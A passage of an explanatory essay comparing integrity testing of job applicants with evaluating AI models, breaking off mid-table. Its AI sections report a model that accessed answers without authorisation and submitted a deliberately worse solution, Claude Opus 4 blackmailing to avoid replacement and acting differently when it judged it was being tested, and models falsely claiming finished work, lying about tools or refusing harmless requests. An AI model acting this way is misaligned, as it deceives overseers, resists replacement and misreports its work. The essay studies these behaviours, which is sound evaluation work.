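In people, the gap between maximum and typical performance comes largely from motivation. Some of Klehe and Anderson's students, for example, may have stopped working to play games after 45 minutes. A model doesn't get tired or bored, but the buyer controls something similar to effort. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and an agent's results depend on its budget, as they did in the Remote Labor Index. A company that chooses an agent based on its score with a large budget and then runs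 it with a small one creates a similar gap.

Long sessions can also change a model's behaviour, because the text it works from changes. At each step, that text includes its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier actions. After several hundred steps, it is very different from a short test question. A summary may have left out an early instruction, or the agent may be building on its own earlier mistake. Because the cause is the text rather than fatigue, a fresh session might help but a pause would not.

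Prompts and tools matter for the same reason. In the experiment that Caban cited, changing the AI model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate. An agent that can issue refunds also has opportunities for misconduct that it lacked in a test where it could only recommend refunds. For an agent, an ordinary day means a particular set of instructions, tools, customers and session lengths. An evaluator can reproduce most of these conditions in a test, unlike a cashier's mood in the study by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli.

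Test scores are a less reliable guide to the maximum performance of models than of people. A job applicant has every reason to do well, so psychologists can usually assume that a good test shows the most that person can do. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its score didn't measure its best work, and hardly measured its honest, ordinary work either.

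People's typical performance also changes over time. Cascio and Aguinis describe research on sewing-machine operators whose rankings shifted from month to month even though the work was routine. A fixed version of a model should perform more consistently, but a supplier can replace every copy the company uses overnight.

Models have an advantage over people as research subjects, because an evaluator can give two identical copies the same task, tell only one that it is a test, and compare the results without either copy remembering the other's attempt. This is close to the comparison that Sackett found missing from nearly all the field studies of people. The main difficulty is keeping the second copy from guessing that it is being tested. The cashiers' tills didn't signal a test, because they recorded every shift whether or not a psychologist was studying it. A company can get the same kind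 of evidence from the logs of an agent's real work.

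## Integrity questionnaires and the dispute over whether they work

Logs of real work exist only after somebody has started the job, but employers want to know before hiring which applicants are likely to steal. Many therefore ask applicants to fill in an integrity test, a questionnaire meant to predict theft, absence and other misconduct at work. Psychologists have argued for more than thirty years about how well these tests work. The two largest reviews of the evidence differ widely in their findings, and nobody has been able to explain why.

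### From the polygraph to the questionnaire

American employers used to rely on the polygraph, which records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. It registers stress, and the examiner has to guess whether lying caused it. According to the legal information site FindLaw, employers gave about four million polygraph tests a year before Congress restricted their use, 70 to 80 per cent of them to choose staff.

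The Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which took effect in December 1988, bars most private employers from even suggesting that an applicant take a lie detector test (Department of Labor, *Fact Sheet #36*, 2008). Security firms and drug distributors may still test some applicants, and any firm may test an employee it reasonably suspects of involvement in a particular loss. The Act does not cover federal, state or local government.

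The Employee Polygraph Protection Act's definition of a lie detector covers mechanical and electrical devices, so printed questionnaires remained legal. These had existed since the 1920s, though Sackett's *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection* traces the early integrity tests to the polygraph industry of the 1960s and 1970s. By 1990 about 6,000 organisations were giving a total of up to five million integrity tests a year. A few states restrict their use. Rhode Island, for example, bars employers from making an integrity test the primary basis for a hiring decision.

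Overt integrity tests include direct questions about dishonesty, such as how honest the applicant is, how many employees steal, and whether taking small things home from work counts as stealing. The idea is that people who steal tend to see theft as common and excusable. Many of these tests also include questions that ask applicants to admit past thefts.

Designers hide the purpose of a personality-based test. They might ask whether the applicant blushes often, makes the bed, loves taking chances or would ever talk back to a boss. They are looking for traits such as impulsiveness, hostility and trouble with authority, which they expect to show up in lateness, absence and violence as well as theft.

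### Two reviews that disagree

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of Congress, examined the tests soon after the polygraph ban. Its *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990) concluded that the research neither supported nor refuted the claim that the tests predict dishonesty. The test publishers objected strongly. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990), in *Integrity Testing*, warned that the OTA paper could mislead businesses and legislators.

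Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt (of Schmidt and Hunter) then pooled every result they could find, including many that publishers sent them. Their *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993) combined 665 validity coefficients and estimated a correlation of 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. Their fuller technical report, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), shows that the 0.41 comes from only 23 of those coefficients, covering 6,674 people. The studies behind them tested applicants and collected the ratings later, which is the right design for evaluating a hiring test.

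The same report gives figures for misconduct from studies of applicants, leaving out confessions. Overt tests correlated 0.39 with misconduct in general and personality-based tests 0.29, but overt tests correlated only 0.13 with theft alone. Employers had bought the overt tests mainly to keep out thieves, but the tests predicted a broad mixture of absence, lateness and rule-breaking better than they predicted theft.

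Two decades later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, pooled 104 studies under stricter rules about which ones to include. Their estimates are lower for every outcome:

| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Misconduct, all sources | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct that people admit | 0.58 | 0.42 |
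| Misconduct from other sources | 0.32 | 0.11 (other people's reports), 0.15 (employers' records) |

The first column, unlike the second, includes a correction for range restriction, but that explains little of the gap. The correction raises Van Iddekinge and colleagues' figure for job performance only from 0.15 to 0.18.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, replied that the new review covered only part of the evidence and included scales that are not integrity tests. They also objected that it examined the features of the studies one at a time, which is a reasonable point because the features tend to occur together. In their own data, studies that relied on confessions usually collected them at the same time as the test, so a difference that appears to come from one feature may come from the other.

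The publishers also replied in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012), objecting that the review left out laboratory experiments, comparisons of contrasting groups such as criminals and job applicants, and studies of store-wide losses.

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) answered in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* that they wanted to know whether a test predicts what an individual does at work. Only about 30 per cent of the studies they could obtain from the earlier review met their standards. Some types of study they excluded had suspiciously high figures, such as corrected validities of up to 0.80 in studies that used polygraph results as the criterion.

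OTA's report gives good reasons for leaving such studies out. In one before-and-after study, a company's losses fell most in the first two months after it replaced the polygraph with a questionnaire. Nearly all its staff at that point must have been hired before the change, so better hiring can't have been the cause. Convicted felons' scores differ from job applicants' by as much as two standard deviations, but that doesn't show that a test can tell apart two applicants without criminal records.

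Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, looked for the source of the disagreement by comparing only the studies that tested applicants, measured outcomes later and did not use self-reports. They thought the rules for excluding studies, the statistical corrections and chance were all unlikely explanations. Even before correction, the average correlation between applicants' test scores and their later job performance was 0.25 in the first review and 0.11 in the second, with about 7,000 people in each. Sackett and Schmitt could not trace the cause because neither team had documented every result it used.

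Sackett and colleagues later settled on a validity of 0.31 for job performance, with the middle 80 per cent of settings ranging from 0.05 to about 0.57. The 0.31 is the average of the two reviews' results for applicants, which they put at 0.44 and 0.18 after new corrections, so it is wrong if either review is right. Roughly two-fifths of the variance comes from the disagreement between the reviews, so not all of the range reflects real differences between workplaces.

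### Faking and coaching

Applicants can tell what an overt test is for, and they have good reason to hide past theft. Sackett reports that scores on both overt and personality-based tests improve substantially when researchers tell people to fake. But the validity estimate of 0.41 came from real applicants, who also had good reason to fake, and Ones and colleagues conclude that faking does not destroy the tests' validity.

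A rough calculation supports them. If every applicant exaggerated by the same amount, their ranking would not change. Suppose that honest answers would correlate 0.30 with later conduct, and that applicants exaggerate by differing amounts unrelated to how honest they are. If the exaggeration varies half as much as the honest answers do, the correlation falls only to 0.27. If it varies just as much, the correlation falls to 0.21. It would fall further if the least honest applicants exaggerated most, which seems quite likely.

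Coaching is harder to judge, because the studies behind the 0.41 all date from before people could look up advice online. OTA warned in 1990 that applicants might learn over time to answer more skilfully. Some psychologists have tried to get round the problem with conditional reasoning tests, which look like puzzles and resist faking until applicants work out what they are for. One question is why American cars have become more reliable. An applicant might answer that carmakers used to know less about building reliable cars, or that they used to build bad ones on purpose to sell spare parts. The second answer suggests a readiness to see hostile motives, which is linked to misconduct, according to the theory behind the tests.

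### Confessions on both sides

The reviews agree that integrity tests predict self-reported misconduct much better than they predict anything other people observe. This may be because the test and the criterion are nearly the same. An overt test may ask whether the applicant has ever stolen from an employer, and the researcher then compares the score with answers to a second questionnaire that asks much the same thing, so someone who likes to look good will give flattering answers on both.

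The most extreme figure in the 1992 report is a corrected correlation of 0.99 between overt test scores and self-reported misconduct among 27,887 employees. No questionnaire predicts behaviour that well, so the two sets of answers must have been almost interchangeable.

OTA called research that checks integrity test scores against applicants' admissions of theft a comparison of two kinds of self-description. OTA also pointed out that admitting a theft is itself an honest act. If researchers can trust applicants to confess, an employer could skip the test and just ask about past thefts. If they can't, the confessions are a poor criterion for judging the test.

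Admissions still carry some information. Ones and colleagues cite research on juvenile delinquents in which admissions correlated about 0.50 with actual behaviour. If integrity tests predict behaviour only through what people are willing to admit, the 2012 review's correlation of 0.42 with self-reports implies a correlation of about 0.21 with actual behaviour. That is higher than the review's figures for records and other people's reports, and it is probably a fairer guess than any of the three.

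### Misconduct that nobody detects

Records have the opposite fault, because employers miss much of the theft. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new employees steal, and a test flags 70 per cent of them and 20 per cent of everyone else. Failing the test then correlates 0.26 with stealing. If the employer catches one thief in five, regardless of their scores, failing the test correlates only 0.11 with getting caught. A study based on records would therefore understate the test's correlation with stealing by more than half.

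This assumes that thieves are caught at random. OTA notes that the thieves who are best at avoiding detection may also be the best at passing the test, in which case the correlation in the records could be higher or lower than the true one.

Undetected theft probably explains part of the low figures. Sackett reports that the tests predict absence, which is hard to hide, better than they predict theft. But Ones and colleagues calculated that even if theft records had a reliability of only 0.30, their estimate of 0.13 for theft would rise only to 0.20. Personnel records presumably also include many absences and late arrivals, so poor detection is unlikely to explain the whole gap between records and confessions.

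### Research by the people who sell the tests

According to OTA, nearly all the early research came from people connected with test publishers. Publishers also asked the agency not to cite their unpublished studies. A critic could reasonably suspect that only the favorable studies became public.

Ones and colleagues found practically no difference in validity between published and unpublished studies. This suggests that journals didn't favor studies with high validities, but it doesn't resolve the suspicion about test publishers, whose staff could have written the published studies as well. Van Iddekinge and colleagues more usefully compared studies by test publishers with studies by other researchers. For job performance, the average corrected validity was 0.27 in the publishers' studies and 0.12 in the others.

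Ones and colleagues reply that this does not prove bias, and they are right that other explanations are possible. For example, publishers may study well-developed commercial tests while academics try out experimental scales. An employer deciding what to buy can ask the publisher for every study of the test, including those in which the test failed, and treat a refusal as a bad sign, without having to settle whether publishers are biased.

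### The person and the situation

Sackett opens his slides on integrity testing with a quiz about $20 in five situations: in a friend's wallet, in a cash drawer, in a cash machine, in extra change handed over by mistake in a shop, and in a wallet lying in the street. Many people who would keep the extra change would never take money from the friend's wallet, which raises the question of whether there is any general trait of honesty to test.

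Sackett answers that the situation affects how many people misbehave, while differences between people affect which ones do. This seems right, and it limits what a test can achieve. A validity study in one shop compares employees who all work under the same rules, so it can't show how much theft the shop would prevent by counting the cash more often.

Some misconduct is also a response to events after hiring. Sackett separates acts that people start for their own reasons, such as greed or excitement, from retaliation against treatment they consider unfair. Personality affects how easily someone feels wronged, but an employer cannot use a questionnaire to predict how the applicant's future manager will behave.

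### Most people who fail would not have stolen

Suppose 1,000 applicants take the same invented test, and 50 of them would steal if hired. The test flags 35 of the 50. It also flags 20 per cent of the 950 who would not steal, which is 190 people. Of the 225 applicants it flags, only 35, or 16 per cent, would steal. That share is small because the base rate of theft is low. Honest applicants outnumber thieves by 19 to 1, so a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

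OTA found the same pattern in five studies by publishers. In these studies, employers hired people regardless of their scores and later recorded who had been caught stealing or doing something similar.

| People hired | Failed the test | Caught, of those who failed | Caught, of those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,790 | 2,220 | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 801 | 329 | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| 527 | 354 | 7.9% | 2.9% |
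| 479 | 238 | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| 61 | 11 | 27.3% | 6.0% |

Between 73 and 97 per cent of those who failed were never caught stealing. Some of them doubtless did steal, but most of the failing results could be correct only if an enormous amount of theft went undetected.

The largest study also shows that a correlation describes a rare outcome poorly. People who failed the test were more than three times as likely to get caught as people who passed, yet the correlation between failing and getting caught was only about 0.08. An employer who saw only the correlation would probably reject the test.

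Ones and colleagues argue that the base rate is no objection to using the tests, because an employer with more applicants than jobs has to turn honest people away anyway. In the invented example, an employer that fills 500 jobs by lottery hires about 25 people who will steal and rejects 475 who would not. Limiting the lottery to the 775 who pass the test lowers those numbers to about 10 and 460, so the test helps both the employer and honest applicants as a group.

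The argument doesn't hold for an employer who would otherwise have hired everyone, and it ignores what happens to particular people. A reliable questionnaire may reject the same honest person at every shop in town, as OTA points out, whereas a lottery turns away different applicants each time. Being labeled dishonest also hurts more than getting a low mark in arithmetic. The applicant can't improve by studying, and someone who once stole but has since reformed must either lie about the past or fail again.

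When the outcome is common, the same test is right about more of the people it flags. If 30 per cent of applicants would go on to commit some kind of misconduct, it would be right about 60 per cent of them. This is one attraction of predicting misconduct in general. In one of OTA's examples, a study of 169 hotel workers, 70 per cent of those who failed later lost or left their jobs, compared with 42 per cent of those who passed. But people leave hotel jobs for many reasons, so the study is better evidence that the test predicts turnover than that it predicts dishonesty.

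### In what sense the tests failed

Integrity tests failed to identify dishonest applicants, which is what employers had used the polygraph to do. On any reading of the evidence, a low score does not justify concluding that a particular person will steal. The evidence that the tests predict observed misconduct is also much weaker than the headline figures suggest, because the highest figures come from confessions.

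Integrity questionnaires can still be useful as one measure among several for sorting a large number of applicants. Both reviews found that scores predicted performance and misconduct, even when someone other than the applicant reported the misconduct. The scores are also nearly unrelated to cognitive ability, so they add information that an ability test misses. If each test has a validity of 0.31 and the two are uncorrelated, their combined validity is about 0.44. If the integrity test's true validity is only 0.18, the combined figure is about 0.36, still above the 0.31 for the ability test alone. The average gap between Black and white candidates is about 0.10 standard deviations on integrity tests, compared with 0.79 on cognitive tests, so adding an integrity test can also reduce adverse impact.

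### Asking a model about itself

Anyone can give a language model an integrity questionnaire in a few minutes, and researchers have given models many personality tests. The answers are often quite consistent, but that doesn't show that they predict behaviour, just as it didn't for people.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard questionnaires on personality and self-control, then set them tasks adapted from psychology experiments. For example, they used a card game to measure risk-taking. To test honesty, they had the models answer factual questions and rate their confidence, to see whether that confidence was justified. To test sycophancy, they had the models answer moral dilemmas, then showed them a user disagreeing.

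Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the same direction as in people, when chance alone would give 50. When the researchers told models to act as agreeable characters, the models described themselves as much more agreeable but were no more likely to give in to the user.

The study has two weaknesses. Half of the models were small, and all are now old. The largest Qwen model matched the human pattern 82 per cent of the time, clearly better than chance, so bigger models may do better. The comparison also assumes that traits mean the same thing in models as in people. A model's answers could predict its behaviour in a pattern that differs from the human one, and this method would count that as a failure.

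*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) addressed the second weakness with 300 new questions about habits known to differ between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers fell into five traits, which the questions measured with high reliability (at least 0.93). Each model also responded five times to each of 20 ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses for the same traits.

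Across the five traits, the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings, with a confidence interval from -0.07 to 0.18. The self-descriptions failed most clearly on guardedness, meaning caution and a tendency to refuse. People agreed more about guardedness than about any other trait, yet their ratings had a correlation of -0.14 with the self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though models that described themselves as wordy did not reliably write more words.

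Contreras also replaced the direct questions with short scenarios and a choice of responses, and the models' new ranking was unrelated to their original one. So an evaluator who finds a model's self-description useless can't assume that a situational judgment test will fix the problem.

Contreras also compared the self-descriptions with ratings by other AI models. For responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to the user, the self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Confessions have a similar problem. Models that describe themselves and models that judge others may share an idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, so a company that checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would wrongly conclude that it worked.

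With 25 models, the estimates for single traits are rough, and the one for responsiveness could be anywhere from -0.21 to 0.46. Neither study put a model in a position to steal, hide a mistake or break a rule for gain, so they don't directly test integrity at work.

Still, there is good reason to expect even less from a model's answers than from an applicant's. A cashier who admits to stealing stock usually remembers doing it, whereas a model normally has no record of its earlier sessions and has been trained by its developers in how to talk about itself. Contreras suggests that this training leads a model to describe itself coherently as a helpful assistant without making its behaviour match. A model that calls itself honest may well be, but a company would have to examine the model's work to find out.

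## Staged tests of honesty and forecasts from real use

An evaluator who wants to see how candidates behave before hiring them has to stage a situation, usually one where they could gain from dishonesty and think they won't be caught. *Employment psychology*, an early textbook, explains why asking them isn't enough. It describes a test in which applicants ranked misdeeds by how reprehensible they were, and objects that "words and actions do not necessarily coincide".

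### Children with a chance to cheat

In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues (1928) reported the results in *Studies in the nature of character*. Some children marked their own test papers after the researchers had secretly copied their answers. Others had to keep their eyes shut while doing a puzzle that was almost impossible without peeping, or handed back a box from which they could have stolen a coin.

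Honest behaviour in any two of these situations correlated at only about 0.20. A teacher who caught a child copying in arithmetic therefore knew little about whether the same child would keep the coin. Hartshorne and May concluded that children mostly learn to be honest in particular situations rather than having a general trait of honesty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) distinguishes stable traits from consistent ones. A trait is stable if someone behaves the same way each time a similar situation comes up, and consistent if they also do so in quite different situations. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris, who deny that most people have broad virtues, still accept stability. Some of their critics reply that people can be consistent by their own standards. For example, a child may think that copying is acceptable but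 stealing is not, and act on that view every time.

A correlation of 0.20 between single acts also doesn't rule out a general tendency, because one act is a very short test. If every pair of situations correlates r, the average over k situations correlates with the average over k others by

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.20 and nine situations, this gives 0.69, but the average over nine situations would correlate only about 0.37 with what the child does in a single new one. An employer can therefore hope to predict a person's conduct over a year, but not what that person will do in a single situation, such as finding a wallet.

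### Dice games and absent nurses

Economists have since found a cheap way to test whether adults cheat in private. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked 669 university students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times and write down each result, with more money for higher numbers. Nobody watched, so no single report could prove a lie. An honest player would average 147 points and have about a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 173, but 34 per cent of the students reported totals above 173.

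The researchers then gave the game to 165 government nurses in the same state, with sweets as the prize because they could not pay officials in cash. In an earlier experiment, Hanna and a co-author had arranged up to nine surprise visits to the nurses' health centres over more than two years to record attendance. Nurses with dice scores above the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent. A nurse's score was unrelated to the attendance of the doctor at the same centre, so the result probably doesn't just reflect badly run centres.

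The study has weaknesses as evidence about hiring. The visits came before the dice game, so the study links cheating to past absence but doesn't show that cheating predicts later absence. The link between absence and the full dice score was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The score was also a noisy measure of cheating, because an honest nurse would beat the nurses' median score of 152 about 31 per cent of the time by luck alone. Such noise weakens a correlation, so the true link between cheating and absence may be stronger than the one the researchers found.

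Four questions about bribery and success at work did not predict the nurses' absence. Hanna and Wang suspect that people can see what such questions are for. The result is discouraging for India's national civil service examination, which added an ethics section in the same period. Ability was also unrelated to dice scores, so choosing the most able applicants would not change how honest the service is.

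Dice games would probably work less well if employers used them to hire. Students who cheat for a few rupees have little to lose, but an applicant who suspects the employer is checking the reported total has a strong reason to give one that looks honest.

### Who applies in the first place

The Indian students who scored above the median in the dice game were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. Wang told a student newspaper that this might not hold outside India (The Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013)). In Denmark, the pattern is reversed.

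Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, studied 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen, three subjects that supply most of Denmark's central administrators. Each student silently guessed the result of a die roll, saw the result, and then reported the guess. A correct guess won money, and each student played 40 rounds. An honest player guesses right one time in six, so the researchers estimated how often each student cheated as

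cheat rate = 6/5 × (correct guesses / 40 − 1/6)

A student who reported 20 correct guesses would have a cheat rate of 40 per cent. Roughly one student in six hardly cheated, and about one in five cheated almost every time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36 per cent of the time on average, and the others 46 per cent. Cheat rates had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so the groups overlap heavily and a preference for public service is a poor guide to any one student's honesty.

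Dishonest Danish students cared more than honest ones did about pay, which is higher in the private sector. When the researchers asked about hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest students. In a separate note, *A Formal Model of Corruption, Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015) suggest that corruption can sustain itself because dishonest people want jobs where they can take bribes, and the bribery continues once they have them. In Germany, Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2019) found that police applicants returned a larger share of the money another player had entrusted to them than people who had not applied.

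None of these experiments with students and applicants followed anyone into a job. But they suggest that the share of dishonest people among applicants varies by country and by pay, and the usefulness of any integrity test depends on that share.

### Wallets handed to the police

Some police forces test serving officers with staged opportunities for misconduct. An undercover investigator might hand in a wallet containing cash and later check whether all the money reached the property store. The officer doesn't know it is a test, so, unlike most examinations, it can measure ordinary conduct.

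Police forces run these tests either on officers chosen at random or on those whom complaints or informants have already pointed to. New York adopted both kinds on a large scale in the 1990s. Random tests there uncovered very little theft, while targeted officers failed much more often. Suppose 2 per cent of all officers would keep the money in a planted wallet, but 20 per cent of those with a record of complaints would. Then 100 random tests would catch about two officers, and 100 targeted tests would catch about 20. The failure rate in random tests estimates how common theft is in the force, while targeted tests help investigators confirm or drop a suspicion.

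A run of passes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 3 per cent of officers would steal, investigators could test 100 at random and still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching nobody. And each test covers only one temptation, so an officer who hands in a wallet may still lie in court to protect a colleague.

Officers soon learn that their force runs such tests, and the force may want them to know, because an officer who can't tell a staged wallet from a real one has to hand in both to be sure of passing. But if officers learn to recognise the staged wallets, the failure rate falls without any drop in theft.

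### Past conduct as a predictor

Targeted tests find more misconduct because a record of complaints is itself evidence. Past behaviour is useful in hiring too. Scored life-history questionnaires, or biodata, have an average validity of 0.38 for job performance. The arithmetic for the schoolchildren suggests this is partly because a life history covers many more occasions than the one or two in a staged test. A life history also covers days when nobody was testing the applicant.

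However, that 0.38 is for performance, and records of misconduct have large gaps because they include only what somebody noticed and wrote down. An employer that asks applicants to fill the gaps is relying on confessions again. When Hanna and Wang asked their students whether they had ever used an agent who arranges bribes for a public service, the answers had no relationship with dice scores. An attendance register is therefore better evidence than a question about attendance. Even a good register is of limited help if the new job brings new temptations, as when a clerk who has never handled money moves to the cash desk.

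A new AI model has no record of real use, but its predecessor usually does. A company can start by predicting that the new model will misbehave about as often as the old one did. This forecast is crude, but it is hard to make a more accurate one.

### Staged misconduct for AI models

Developers also give models staged opportunities for misconduct. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", which put 16 models from several developers to work in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from company email that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs.

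Anthropic had built the scenario so that blackmail looked like almost the only way to avoid replacement, and said it knew of no such case in real use. In another version, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. Later Claude models have almost never blackmailed anyone in this scenario. They may be better behaved, or they may have recognised the scenario, which was famous by then.

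Critics object that such tests show what a model can do, not how often it will do it. The expected rate of misconduct in use is the chance that a situation arises multiplied by the chance that the model misbehaves in it, summed over all situations. A staged test estimates only the chance of misbehaviour, and only in one situation. If a situation like the one in Anthropic's test arose once in 10 million conversations, a model that resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time would do so about once in those 10 million. A model that told a small lie in 0.2 per cent of conversations would tell 20,000 lies over the same number of conversations.

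The objection is correct, but the tests are still useful. One case of blackmail may do more harm than thousands of small lies, and a company would want warning of it. A high failure rate is informative whatever the base rate, because it shows that the model's training did not rule the behaviour out. A low rate is much harder to interpret, for the same reason that a falling failure rate among police officers is hard to interpret.

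### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, comes close to a predictive validity study of models' conduct. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and removed information that could identify the users. They cut each conversation off just after a message from the user and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then counted how many replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concerned conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

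After release, the same graders counted the same things in the new model's real conversations. In personnel selection terms, the simulated rate is the predictor and the real rate is the criterion. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply mainly to consumer chat.

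Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides their mistakes. A grader that misses a certain kind of lie will miss it both times, and the forecast will look accurate. The study therefore tests whether simulation predicts the graders' results after release.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were close to true predictions, because the researchers made the earlier ones in retrospect. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found and corrected two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured their method. The table shows how often simulation did better than two simpler forecasts at each stage.

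| Stage | Better than the previous model's rate | Better than a forecast from challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20 | 7 of 9 |
| Registered after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

OpenAI already uses the challenging prompts in launch decisions. They come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved and cover only nine of the content categories.

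### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast for a release decision is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Across three releases and nine content categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Forecasts from simulation got the direction right in 12 of these (92 per cent), and forecasts from the challenging prompts did so in seven (54 per cent).

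The gap is less certain than the percentages make it look, because there were only 13 cases. Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts were about extremism, where no model gave an unsafe response to any prompt. The prediction was therefore no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. That is reasonable, since a test that every model passes can't show which is worse, but a few harder prompts might have revealed a difference. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4. Simulation got all four right, and the challenging prompts got two.

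### Why a correlation of 0.91 brought so little gain

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and outcomes across 60 pairs (20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases). The correlation was calculated on a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as one from 10 to 100. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. A validity of 0.91 would be extraordinarily high in personnel psychology.

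But for GPT-5.4, simulation did no better than assuming the new model would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.66).

The two results are compatible because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, the rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Anyone who knows that models invent facts much more often than they praise extremists can forecast the order fairly well and get a high correlation. The correlation between forecast and outcome, calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, is about 0.88. It is about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast. The wide spread in rates raises both correlations, much as including outdated models raises the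 correlation between benchmarks.

A more demanding check is to correlate the predicted change from GPT-5.2 with the actual change. On the same figures, the correlation is about 0.39, and with only 20 categories the true value could be close to zero. The low correlation is mostly due to one category, calculator hacking. Without it, the correlation is about 0.73. The table shows calculator hacking and four other categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

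| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a striking success, because no one could have predicted from the old rate that it would triple. For invented facts, a company would have expected the problem to halve, but it grew.

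Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did best where behaviour changed most. Where the real rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of 11 categories, compared with only three of the other nine. But a company can't use this finding before release, because it knows only which forecasts differ from the old rate, not which rates will move. On the published figures, eight forecasts differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five had the direction right, and four were closer to the outcome than the old rate was. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the predicted rate isn't yet reliable.

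The criterion also changes over time. In many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI adjusts a model's standing instructions after release, so some of these shifts do not come from the model itself.

### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have caught it before that release. Nobody had thought to write a test for it, and the ability to catch such problems is one of the method's main attractions. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulated rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 21 times higher.

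To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. This should have fixed the forecast if the errors came from a change in what users asked for. Most of the largest errors remained, so the simulated tools and software must have differed from the real ones. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues regard the differences as an engineering problem and say they have since fixed the main suspected cause. They may be right, but only forecasts for later models can confirm it.

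### Can the model tell?

Replayed conversations look real because they are real up to the last reply. Williams and colleagues checked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, and they searched the model's reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment and for any thoughts about oversight or grading. The staged tests in the table check whether a model will scheme, meaning secretly work against the people it serves.

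| | Real use | Simulated use | Staged scheming tests | SWE-bench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
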